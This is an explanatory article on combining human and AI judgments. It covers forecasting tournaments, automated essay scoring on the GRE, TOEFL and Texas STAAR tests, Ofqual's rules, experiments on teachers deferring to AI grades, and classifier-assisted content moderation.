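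Metaculus avoided this by asking about events that hadn't happened yet. Between January and April 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters competed against a team of ten AI bots chosen for doing well on other questions. On the 99 questions that both teams answered, the bots trailed by an average of 1.25 points (the 95% interval for the bots' score minus the forecasters' was −4.87 to 2.37). A year earlier, they had trailed by 20 points.

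The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability the bots gave the actual outcome and the probability the professionals gave it. A gap of 1.25 points is like the bots giving the actual outcome 79% when the professionals gave it 80%, and a gap of 20 points is like the bots giving it 65%.

Individually, the professionals did better than this suggests, and nine of the ten beat every bot. But the professionals could see and discuss each other's forecasts, so each benefited from the team's knowledge. The bots worked separately, and combining their forecasts improved on the best bot. The bots also had a small timing advantage because they forecast in the last 90 minutes of the three days that the professionals had for each question, when there might be newer information.

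The strongest bots in the tournament used models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and more capable models have come out since.

Experts and AI systems are now so close in accuracy that this is a good time to combine their forecasts. When the person and the machine are equally accurate, the formula gives each a weight of one half, however closely their errors are correlated, as long as the errors aren't identical. At a correlation of 0.6, an equal split cuts the error variance by 20%. The planner's errors are 50% larger than her software's, so at the same correlation, adding her forecast could cut the software's error variance by less than 1%. The tournament also gives some evidence that experts and bots make different mistakes. The experts did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The bots were ahead on questions that asked for a number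 and behind on the other types, although there were too few of each type to be confident that this pattern would recur.

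## How do high-stakes tests combine human and machine essay scores?

Large essay exams have used parallel judging for years. On the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, a person and a program have both scored essays since 2008. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, calls its program e-rater. Combining two separate scores for the same essay is called double-scoring.

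Unlike forecasts and bail decisions, essay scores can't be checked against a later outcome, so testing companies judge a scoring program mainly by how well it agrees with human markers.

### One essay, three designs

Suppose a marker gives an essay 4 on the GRE's scale from 0 to 6, and the program gives it 2.5.

Under *check scoring*, which Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe, the human score stands if the program's score is close to it. Otherwise, a second marker reads the essay and the student gets the average of the two human scores. The program's score never counts towards the result. According to the test-preparation company PowerScore, the GRE's threshold was half a point. The gap here is 1.5 points, so a second marker reads the essay. If she gives it 3, the final score is 3.5.

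Under *averaging*, which ETS calls contributory scoring, the program's score counts toward the final score. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* explains that the GRE averages the human and machine scores if they closely agree. If they don't, a second marker again decides, and our essay gets the same 3.5. The two designs give different results only when the scores are close. If the program had given 3.6, the student would have got 4 under check scoring and 3.8 under averaging. With a half-point threshold, averaging can move a score by at most a quarter of a point.

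In *machine-led scoring*, the program scores every essay. People then score a random sample and the doubtful cases, and their scores replace the program's. The program has to flag its own doubtful scores, because there are no human scores yet to compare them with. If our essay is in neither group, the student gets 2.5, and nobody finds out that a marker would have given it 4.

The table shows the essay's final score under each design, with the GRE's threshold and a much looser one. It assumes that a second marker, if needed, gives the essay a 3.

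| Design | Half-point threshold | Two-point threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Check scoring | 3.5 | 4 |
| Averaging | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| Machine-led, if a person scores it | 4 | 4 |
| Machine-led, if nobody does | 2.5 | 2.5 |

### Why markers don't see the program's score

Texas uses machine-led scoring for its state school tests. The Texas Education Agency's technical report on the reading and writing tests, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, says that human markers receive essays without the program's score, to keep the two scores independent.

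A marker who saw the program's score would probably move towards it. If she moved 39% of the way, as people do on average in studies of advice, a gap of 0.8 points would shrink to 0.49. On a test with a half-point threshold for calling in a second marker, nobody else would read the essay. Human and program scores would agree more closely, but the human score would be a weaker check on the program.

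Texas also uses its markers' scores to retrain the program. If markers had drifted towards the program's scores, some of the program's mistakes would end up in the training data for the next version. Keeping all the scores hidden also prevents markers from learning to judge more like the program, as people in the re-arrest experiments seem to have done after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers.

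### Reliability and bias on the GRE and TOEFL

Check scoring leaves most essays with a single human score, which can depend on who happened to read the essay. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, compared six ways of calculating scores on six samples of essays and argued for averaging the human and machine scores instead. As with forecasts, averaging helps most when the person and the program make different mistakes.

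In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) found some evidence that markers seem to follow rules with conditions, while e-rater adds up weighted features of the text. For example, a marker might refuse a high score to any essay that doesn't answer the question, however good its grammar, whereas in a weighted sum good grammar can make up for other faults.

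However, averaging also carries the program's biases into the final scores. Ramineni and Williamson studied the version of the GRE from before a major revision. E-rater's average scores for some demographic groups differed notably from the human averages, but check scoring kept these differences from harming anyone's result. If a program scores a group's essays 0.4 points too low, the group loses nothing directly under check scoring, about 0.2 points under averaging and the full 0.4 if the program scores alone.

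In principle, a biased program can affect results even under check scoring, because it influences which essays get a second reading. Suppose two essays both deserve 3.5, but one marker gives the first a 4 and another gives the second a 3. If the program gives both essays 3, only the first gets a second reading. If that reading gives it 3.5, its final score is 3.75, while the other essay stays at 3. On average, the two scores are an eighth of a point too low, a quarter of the program's own error.

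*A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Attali, Williamson and colleagues, 2014) tested check scoring with a deliberately biased program, to simulate ETS training it on weaker students. The number of essays needing another reader rose by 5% to 8%, but agreement between the final writing scores improved, probably because the extra disagreements brought in more human readers. With check scoring, some of a program's faults therefore raise the cost of scoring instead of producing wrong scores.

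FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* describes a 2012 study of the TOEFL, ETS's test of English for foreign students. E-rater tended to score essays by students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher than people did. Some of these students may have memorised well-organised paragraphs that had little to do with the question, a mismatch human markers would easily notice.

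The TOEFL has since moved towards machine-led scoring. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* says the company's AI engine will score writing and speaking in the 2026 version of the test. It calls human rating critical because the engine learns from human scores. The blog TOEFL Resources quotes another ETS document as saying that AI "manages most of the scoring" while people review a sample. Sabancı University's *2026 TOEFL iBT*, a notice for applicants, says both people and AI evaluate the answers. ETS doesn't seem to have published how many answers people score.

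The GRE appears to have kept a human marker for every essay. ETS says e-rater is used together with human ratings on that test, but this description may be out of date, because it mentions two essays and ETS's *Overview of the Analytical Writing Measure* now lists only one. ETS therefore seems to use averaging for the GRE and machine-led scoring for the other test.

### Texas gives most of the scoring to a program

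Texas redesigned its state tests, called STAAR, to include far more written answers, which take people a long time to score. In December 2023, the state began scoring most of these answers with a computer program. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The Austin Chronicle reports different figures from the state education agency, a drop of almost 10,000 scorers from about 15,000, and puts the savings at about $9.8 million.

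The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes a program that learns from answers people have already scored, then scores every new answer written in English. Trained markers also score at least a quarter of these answers, and their scores are final. People score all answers to the Spanish version of the test.

In spring 2024, the program scored about 9.7 million answers on the reading and writing tests, and people rescored 28% of them for the reasons shown in the table.

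| Reason | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Unusual text or scores | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| All answers scored by people | 27.8% | 29.2% |

"Confidence" here is a second program's estimate of how likely the score is to match a human one. Texas sends the lowest tenth of answers for confidence to human scorers. The actual share was higher because the contractor retrained the scoring program after the test, and an answer went to a person if it fell in the lowest tenth under either version. The scoring program agreed less well with people on these answers, so the estimate was useful. But if the program gives a badly wrong score with high confidence, a person will usually see the answer only if it is in the random tenth.

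Fixed rules also gave about 10% of essays a zero without sending them to a person, mostly because the essays had eight words or fewer or because at least 80% of their text matched the reading passage or the question. Among third graders (about eight or nine years old), the figure was about 16%.

### What agreement with people shows

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of essays that two scorers give the same score. It can be misleading when most essays get the same score. If people give 90% of essays a 3, a program that gives every essay a 3 will agree with them 90% of the time without telling good essays from bad ones.

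Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for this and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the two scores / average squared gap if the scores were paired at random)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The program that always gives a 3 would get 0.

In the random sample of short answers, two people gave the same score 84.8% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.82. The program matched the human score 87.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.86. The comparison slightly favours the program because an expert had settled some disagreements between markers, which made the human score more reliable than one marker's. Some of the answers in the sample had also been used to train the program.

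Essays are harder to score. Texas adds up two markers' scores to give each essay up to 6 points for ideas and up to 4 for grammar and spelling. On sixth-grade essays, the program's score for ideas matched the human total exactly only 52% of the time and was at least two points away 13% of the time. Kappa was still 0.88 because students' scores varied widely. Pairing the program's scores with human scores at random would have produced an average squared gap of about 9.6, while the actual gap was about 1.2. The program can therefore broadly tell strong essays from weak ones, but its score for an individual student could still easily be a point higher or lower than the human total.

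Neither measure shows whether the human scores were right. A program can agree with markers more closely than they agree with each other and still repeat mistakes they share. Suppose markers share a view of what makes an essay good but each makes random errors, so that two markers' scores correlate at 0.8. A program that reproduced the shared view perfectly would correlate at about 0.89 (the square root of 0.8) with each marker, even if that view was wrong because, say, all the markers overrated long essays.

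Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that England's exam regulator published in January 2026, has a similar central objection, that agreement with human marks isn't enough to show that an exam measures what it is supposed to. The paper adds that the evidence needed depends on the program's aim. A program should copy the markers' habits, including the bad ones, if it is meant to predict human marks, but not if it is meant to improve on them.

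Comparing average scores is at least a way to tell whether a program is harsher than people. In the random sample from spring 2024, the program's average essay score on a 10-point scale was between 0.10 points lower and 0.21 points higher than the human average, depending on the grade. This is good evidence that the program wasn't generally harsh that year, although the sample left out the essays that had received an automatic zero.

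### Disputed scores in Texas

Texas school districts can pay $50 to have a person rescore a test, and they get the money back if the score rises. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that Dallas submitted 5,420 tests in 2025 and 35% received higher scores. Across Texas, scores had risen on nearly 6,200 of about 21,600 rescored tests by then. At one Dallas high school, seven students went from failing their English test to passing it.

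Even a fair program could produce rates this high. Scores can't go down on review, so random disagreement between scorers can only raise them. In the 2024 sample, the program's score for each part of an essay differed from the human score in about 40–50% of cases. If half of those differences were in the student's favour, 20–25% of randomly chosen essays would gain points on a given part. Districts also request reviews of tests whose scores they expect to rise.

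The third-grade results are harder to explain in this way. Scores rose on about 85% of the roughly 450 third-grade tests from Dallas, and by four or more points out of ten on nearly 40%. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of rescored third-grade tests. In spring 2024, the program's score differed from the human score by two or more points on only 7–8% of third-grade essays for each part. Either the schools were very good at finding the program's worst mistakes, or something went wrong with that grade in 2025. Automatic zeros are one possible cause, if the state still used similar rules and the human rescorers gave credit for partly copied essays.

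Several districts sued Texas in 2024, partly over computer scoring, and a Texas court ruled against them in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister reasoned that rescoring can show that the program and a person disagreed, but not which was right. That is true, but the same reasoning weakens the state's own evidence, because Texas trains its program to match human scores and tests it by how often it does. The state also gives the human score priority whenever there is one.

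Texas also uses the results to grade schools and can take over districts with low scores. The Austin Chronicle reports that after Arlington's school district had tests rescored, 38 of its schools received higher scores in December 2025, and some moved up a letter grade. A poor district that can't risk the fees may miss such corrections. The state could check the scoring more reliably by having people rescore a random sample of essays, including the automatic zeros, without seeing the original scores, and publishing how many scores fell and how many rose.

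### How language models compare with trained markers

The Texas program and e-rater were trained on essays that people had scored. A general-purpose language model can mark an essay from written instructions alone, so a testing company does not have to train a new program for each question. But then nobody has fitted the model's scores to those of human markers.

FutureEd reports that two ETS researchers, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang, had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, score 13,121 essays by American students aged roughly 13 to 18. They gave the model the same 1–6 scale and scoring guide that expert markers used, but no example essays. Its average score was 2.8, compared with 3.7 for the experts. The experts gave the top score of 6 to 732 essays, and the model gave it to three.

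Asian American students lost more points than others when the model scored their essays. Experts gave them 4.3 on average and the model gave them 3.2, a gap of 1.1 points, against about 0.9 for white, black and Hispanic students. ETS could correct for the model's low scoring by adding 0.9 to every score, but Asian American students would still average about 0.2 points less than the experts gave them. This may be partly because the model rarely gave high scores and Asian American students wrote the best essays. Comparing students from different groups whose essays received the same human scores would help test this.

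The bias was in the opposite direction from e-rater's on the TOEFL, so a testing company can't assume that a new program has the same biases as the old one.

Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) describes a smaller study of 50 undergraduate biology essays. The researchers gave two versions of ChatGPT seven marking criteria and tried four kinds of instructions. In all but one case, the models' average marks were higher than the human ones. The models tended to mark weak essays higher than people had and strong essays lower. On one essay, the difference was 40 marks out of 100.

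Some of that pattern would appear even with a perfect marker. If only one person marked each essay, some of the lowest marks will be too low by chance, and some of the highest too high. Any independent second marker, human or machine, will tend to give those essays less extreme marks. Researchers would need a second human mark to find out how much of the effect comes from the model. But chance can't plausibly explain why GPT-4o gave only three top scores where experts gave 732.

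The two studies' averages went in opposite directions, so neither shows that language models in general are too harsh or too generous. The studies also tested particular models and instructions, and newer models or instructions that include a few example essays might produce better marks. A harsh or generous model could still be useful in check scoring, where its scores are used to find essays that need another look, once the testing company has adjusted the model's average. But a model that gave nearly every essay a middling score would send too many of the best and worst essays to a second marker.

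### What England's regulator allows

England has ruled out the Texas approach for its national qualifications. In September 2023, Ofqual, the exam regulator, told exam boards that they may not use AI as the only marker of a student's work. Its reasons were that its rules require human judgment in marking decisions and that AI marking could be biased, inaccurate or hard to explain (Ofqual, 2024). *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, a notice from the exam board Gateway Qualifications, traces the requirement for human judgment to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person.

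Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026, but its regulatory approach remains the same, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from an association of teachers of deaf children. Williamson's working paper describes Ofqual's ban as covering AI as the "sole or primary marker", so an exam board couldn't comply just by having people check a small sample of the machine's marks.

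Check scoring fits these rules much better, since a person gives every mark and the program only helps decide which essays need another reader. Ofqual says it supports work on using AI for this kind of quality assurance. Whether averaging fits is less clear, because a person marks every essay but the program's score changes the result. Williamson treats how much human involvement is needed as an open question.

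Appeals are another reason to keep a human mark. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students should be able to ask why they got their mark. They can currently request a second human review, which he said would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

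## Do teachers correct a wrong grade that is already on the page?

Testing companies can hide a program's score from their markers, but a teacher who uses an AI grading tool usually sees its suggested grade beside the student's work. The school relies on her to notice when that grade is wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how well teachers notice these errors, and whether it matters if they think the grade came from an AI system or a colleague.

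### A score of 5 for work worth 8 or 2

The researchers recruited 1,339 working teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw an exercise in their own subject, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek, with a list showing which of the five parts of the student's answer were correct. The exercise already had a grade of 5 out of 10. The teacher then entered the grade they thought it deserved.

The 5 was too low in the harsh version, where four of the five parts were correct and the fair grade was 8. It was too high in the lenient version, where only one part was correct and the fair grade was 2. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher to one version. They told some teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grading system. The main outcome was the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged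 would have a gap of 3 in either version, and one who followed the list would have a gap of 0.

| Version | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected a harsh score less when they thought it came from an AI. The paper's headline figure, a 22% larger gap, adjusts for each teacher's subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%, and adjusting only for subject and county gives a difference of 0.26 points. All three are reasonable estimates, so the AI label probably reduced teachers' corrections by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a 10-point scale.

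For lenient scores, the label made no detectable difference, although the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. When the researchers analysed both versions together, the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient scores. This result would be more convincing if they had publicly predicted it. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, registered a plan for 600 teachers and a single comparison, between a human and an AI first grader. The public version of the plan mentions "different hypothetical scenarios" but not harsh and lenient scores.

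### How much error remained under either label

The label explains only a small part of the gap. Even when a harsh score came from a colleague, teachers' final grades were still 1.4 points from a grade they could have worked out by counting the correct parts. The gaps were larger for lenient scores. When an AI was too generous, the average gap was 1.8 points by the paper's own figures, although the paper says at one point that teachers "fully close the gap" in this case.

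Goulas and colleagues say that teachers anchored strongly on the suggested score. The experiment can't establish this, because nobody graded the same exercise without a suggested score. Teachers also disagree a good deal without one. When each teacher graded another exercise earlier in the survey, apparently with no score attached, the standard deviation of the grades was about 2.2 points. At that spread, a typical teacher would be about 1.8 points from the average, which is as large as the gaps in the experiment.

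Some of that variation arose because teachers of different subjects graded different exercises. The list of correct parts should also have made teachers' grades more similar, so the 5 probably influenced some of them. But others may have noticed the mistake and still been unwilling to give any student a 2, whatever score was already there. In comments at the end of the survey, teachers mentioned illness, learning difficulties and troubled families. One asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat a year.

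The experiment also doesn't test the order of judging, because every teacher saw the 5 before grading. It measures the effect of the label only when the advice comes first. A teacher who had first written down an 8 might have stuck to it. But if she had then moved 39% of the way towards the 5, as people do on average in studies of advice, she would have ended at 6.8, which is 1.2 points below her first grade. That gap is only a little smaller than the ones the researchers found for harsh scores.

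### Why a harsh AI score might be harder to overrule

After grading, teachers rated whoever had given the 5 on ability, fairness, responsibility and two other qualities. Goulas and colleagues argue that a harsh AI seemed competent, so teachers left more of its score in place. They attribute 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. (The shares add up to more than 100% because they come from separate calculations.)

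This explanation is hard to reconcile with teachers' ratings of the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. If teachers defer to graders they consider able, they should have deferred less to the AI. The ratings also came after the grades, so teachers may have been justifying what they had just done. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the most surprising result was the contrast between teachers' low opinion of AI and their behaviour.

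Perhaps teachers assume that a colleague who gives a 5 for four correct parts has made a mistake, but that a program may be applying a rule they don't know about. The experiment didn't test this explanation. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but the researchers warn that the differences between groups are uncertain.

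If teachers are less likely to correct a harsh score from an AI than one from a colleague, good students could be hurt the most. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a 2026 test of three leading AI systems on more than 750 psychology essays. The systems matched the human degree class only about half the time and often misjudged the best and worst work. An AI that gives middling grades to everyone is too harsh on the best students and too lenient on the weakest.

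### Markers who graded before seeing the AI's grade

The largest test of human-first marking comes from hiring. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, worked with a Ghanaian charity that recruits graduates to teach in poor rural schools. Its staff and former fellows graded six essay answers from each of 697 applicants from 1 to 5. For a randomly chosen group of applications, the graders entered a grade, saw the grade from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and then entered a final grade.

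Evaluators' first grades matched GPT-4's for 36% of answers, which is not far below how often two evaluators agreed on the same answer (44%). When an evaluator and GPT-4 disagreed, the evaluator revised the grade in 28.5% of cases. The final grade still differed from GPT-4's in 80.6% of these disagreements.

Evaluators were much more willing to lower a grade than to raise one. They revised 62% of their grades when GPT-4's was lower, but only 23% when it was higher. This resembles the Greek teachers' deference to harsh AI scores, but here it is sensible because GPT-4's grades averaged 0.7 points higher than the evaluators'. A low grade from GPT-4 was therefore stronger evidence of a weak answer than a low grade from a stricter marker would be.

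The charity then interviewed applicants whose total grade was high enough. The interviewers didn't know how the essays had been graded, so job offers can be used to check the grades. When people graded alone, 20.6% of applicants received a job offer. Showing evaluators GPT-4's grade raised that share by an estimated 4.9 percentage points, which could be chance. Using GPT-4's grades alone to choose who got an interview raised it by 17.4 points, partly because those grades were generous and more people were interviewed as a result.

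A fairer comparison is between the top 30 or so applicants under each method. About 31% of them received offers when people graded alone, 43% when people had GPT-4's help and 57% when GPT-4 decided. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance, so the results suggest, but don't quite show, that evaluators would have chosen better candidates by following GPT-4 more often. One reason they didn't follow it more was that they grew suspicious of answers apparently written with a language model, although the grading rules didn't penalise this.

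The study also suggests that people can make a first judgment less carefully when they know help is coming. Evaluators learned at the start of each application whether they would see GPT-4's grades. On applications where they would see them, they spent about 10% less time on an answer before entering their first grade. Grading these applications still took 13–17% longer overall because evaluators then had a second screen to consider.

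*Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* tested people closer to the classroom. In this 2024 study, ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones marked 50 English essays by Chinese high-school students. They then saw an AI's scores, with explanations and a measure of its confidence, and could revise their own. Agreement with the official scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, changed as follows:

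| Who marked | Before seeing the AI's scores | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| AI alone | – | 0.73 |

The trainees improved clearly, but they would have done better by copying the AI. The teachers' smaller improvement could be chance. Nobody marked the essays a second time without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from marking them again. The researchers had also trained the AI on official scores from the same exams, so moving towards its scores would bring markers closer to the official scores whether or not the official scores were right.

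In an even smaller study, *Exploring Pre-Service Teachers' Cognitive Processes and Calibration* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2024), four trainee teachers marked students' answers alone and then again with an automated system's help. Like the evaluators in Ghana, everyone who saw the AI's scores in these two studies had already given their own marks.

### Marking with the AI's view already on the screen

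*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared unaided work with the advice-first order in a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an economics course at the University of Michigan. For half the students on each assignment, the assistants wrote feedback unaided. For the rest, the assistants saw an AI's judgment of whether the essay met each item in the marking guide, along with a draft comment they could use, edit or discard. The software left the score boxes empty, so the assistants had to enter every score themselves.

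Students who received the AI-assisted feedback wrote second drafts that were about half a standard deviation better, but they did no better on a later test. The trial measured how useful the feedback was, not how accurate the assistants' marks were. According to the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, the assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgments and corrected the other 12%. These figures don't show how many of the AI's mistakes the assistants missed.

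Written comments may help a teacher notice a bad grade. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a pilot in which volunteer teachers in the Puget Sound region of Washington State used an AI grading platform. They valued its comments more than its scores, and had to step in when the two didn't match. A teacher who sees only a score of 5 out of 10 has no such mismatch to notice, though the Greek teachers did have a list of what was correct.

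*AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment* (Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues, 2026) compared marking with and without AI drafts at an Australian university. The six assessors worked faster with the drafts, but they marked different portfolios in the two conditions, so the researchers caution against attributing the change to the AI.

### A trial that would compare the two orders

No published study seems to have randomly assigned teachers to mark either before or after seeing an AI's grade. A trial of this kind would need four groups marking the same essays:

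- One marks without any AI grade.
- One marks twice without any AI grade, to show how much a second look helps.
- One sees the AI's grade from the start.
- One marks first, then sees the AI's grade and can revise.

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) reports a trial of whether academic peer reviewers stick too closely to their own first score. Reviewers scored a paper, saw an improved version and could then revise their score. To know how far the scores should have moved, the researchers needed a control group that scored only the improved version. The revised scores were about the same as the control group's, so the researchers found no evidence of anchoring.

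The essays would also need reference marks from people who had never seen the AI's grades. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a lecturer marked 35 handwritten university exams with the students' names covered, and wrote down every mark before opening any of the AI's. But a single lecturer can be wrong, so the trial should average the marks of several people working separately.

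The AI's grades should be a realistic mix of right and wrong, with both harsh and lenient errors, and teachers should know how often the AI is right. The essays shouldn't come with a list of correct answers, because real ones don't. Researchers could compare how far each group's final marks were from the reference marks, separately for essays the AI graded well and badly. They should also record how long marking took. If judging first helps only because teachers spend longer on each essay, a school might do better to give them that time without the AI.

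The trial would need about 300 teachers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points, if each teacher marked one essay and grades varied as much as they did in the Greek experiment. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 1,200 teachers per group. Having each teacher mark a whole class's essays would reduce these numbers and be closer to the real job, as long as each teacher used only one order throughout.

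## What happens when moderators check the machine's decision instead of making their own?

Content moderators often face the same problem as the Greek teachers who found a grade already on the page. A program called a classifier has usually sorted a post into a category, such as "hate speech" or "allowed", before a moderator opens it. The moderator may see only that the program flagged the post, or also which rule it supposedly breaks and which part of the post breaks it. Few published studies seem to have tested how this affects working moderators, so most of the evidence comes from online workers doing similar tasks.

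### How a post reaches a moderator

On large social media sites, classifiers decide whether to leave a post up, take it down or send it to a person, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. The Board reviews moderation decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta says its technology removes most violating posts before anyone reports them. People review the harder cases, such as posts with complex language or a meaning that depends on context.

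Machine learning also affects which posts moderators see first. Tech Brew's *Machine learning moves up the moderation stack* (2020) reports that Facebook, which then had about 15,000 moderators, began using it in November 2020 to sort the review queue. Meta now ranks posts by how much harm they could do, how quickly people are sharing them and how likely they are to break the rules.

Sometimes no human reviews a decision. Quartz reports that during the Israel–Hamas war, Meta removed a post and then rejected the user's appeal based only on a classifier's score. An appeal can give a human reviewer private information, such as the user's explanation that a post is satire or condemns what it shows. The Oversight Board (2024) recommends letting users add such context.

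Meta's description of the process doesn't mention whether reviewers see the classifier's label or score. Hiding both wouldn't make their judgments fully independent, because reviewers who know that a classifier picked out the posts have good reason to be more suspicious of them than of posts in general. A platform could weaken that reason by mixing randomly chosen posts into the queue.

### Hints for video moderators

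*A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports tests with working moderators at Google, who had limited time for each video and hundreds of detailed rules to remember. Some moderators reviewed videos without help, while others saw line graphs along the video's timeline that peaked where a model predicted a violation. In a later version, the model also marked segments that seemed to break a rule and named the rule. Moderators could accept or reject each suggestion.

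Two ordinary moderators and one more experienced expert reviewed each video separately, and the researchers treated the expert's decision as correct. Precision is the share of videos marked as violations that were actual violations, and recall is the share of actual violations that moderators caught. The table shows relative changes, so a rise from 50% to 55% would appear as +10%.

| Videos | Comparison | Precision | Recall |
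|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | Graphs, against no hints | +10% | +1% |
| All kinds | Marked segments added, against graphs alone | +10% | +6% |
| Only videos with hints | Graphs, against no hints | +4% | +4% |
| Only videos with hints | Marked segments added, against graphs alone | +7% | +14% |

The hints seem to have helped, especially the marked segments. But the segments covered 18 kinds of violation and the graphs only seven, so the wider coverage may explain much of the improvement. The researchers didn't publish the underlying accuracy figures or margins of error.

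The researchers saw little sign that moderators were accepting hints without checking. The better evidence is that 56% of the violations moderators reported didn't overlap with any hint, so they were still looking elsewhere. Moderators also accepted 35% of the marked segments, close to the 40% that the researchers had set as the model's minimum precision, but this is weak evidence because it doesn't show whether they accepted the right ones. If 40 out of 100 hints are right, a moderator who accepts 35 could have picked 35 right ones, or 20 right ones and 15 wrong ones.

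Moderators who got hints had them from the start, so the tests don't show whether watching the video first would be better. Watching first would use up some of the time that hints save. With the graphs, moderators spent 14% less time on violating videos longer than ten minutes.

### Why auditors work without seeing the first decision

In blind second review, an auditor labels a post without seeing the earlier decision. Quality teams use this method because an auditor who can see that decision may go along with it.

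Suppose moderators make 1,000 yes/no decisions and get 100 wrong. An auditor who sees their decisions and objects to only 40 of the mistakes will report an error rate of 4%, when the true rate is 10%. A blind auditor who is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the moderators', will disagree with 95 of the 100 wrong decisions and 45 of the 900 right ones. The team therefore can't count every disagreement as a moderator's error, but if a third person settles all 140 disagreements correctly, the team will find 95 of the 100 mistakes.

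The auditor also needs to judge without seeing the classifier's label. If she and the moderator both see it, they may agree only because both followed it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of studies that measure label quality by how often people agree when they all saw the same machine suggestions. It also cites research in which people who corrected a machine's labels made more systematic errors than people who labelled from scratch, and combining several people's labels wouldn't remove those errors.

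Google's experts did not see the moderators' decisions, but they may have seen the model's hints, since Deodhar and colleagues describe them as "looking beyond ML-hints". If so, the reference decisions could share some of the model's mistakes.

### When rejecting a suggestion takes extra work

Beck and colleagues tested how the design of a review task affects the errors people miss. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves but presented them as suggestions an AI had copied from the tables. They knew from earlier expert labelling which suggestions were right, and they scored only the last seven tables, where four were wrong.

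Some participants could reject a suggestion by clicking "incorrect", while others also had to enter the right figure. The second group rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more of the AI's errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the first group, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject suggestions without making them clearly better or worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones.

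Such reluctance does little harm if the AI is nearly always right, but platforms employ moderators partly to catch the classifier's mistakes, and reluctant moderators would catch fewer. Moderators could become reluctant in the same way if they have to choose another rule or write an explanation whenever they overrule a label. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could decide whether each suggestion is wrong and another could supply the corrections.

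The researchers also varied whether the AI's first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% of participants would get a £0.75 bonus. Neither meaningfully affected how people handled the other seven suggestions.

People's attitudes mattered more. In a survey a week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had given their views on AI and automation, and the more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate. Beck and colleagues conclude that it matters who does the reviewing. However, four of the seven suggestions were wrong, which favoured people inclined to reject them. Someone who rejected every suggestion would have been right 57% of the time. Sceptics might do worse than other people when checking an AI that is rarely wrong.

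Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Checking moderation decisions is probably more like catching this last kind of error, since moderators have to apply detailed policies to posts that may not fit them neatly.

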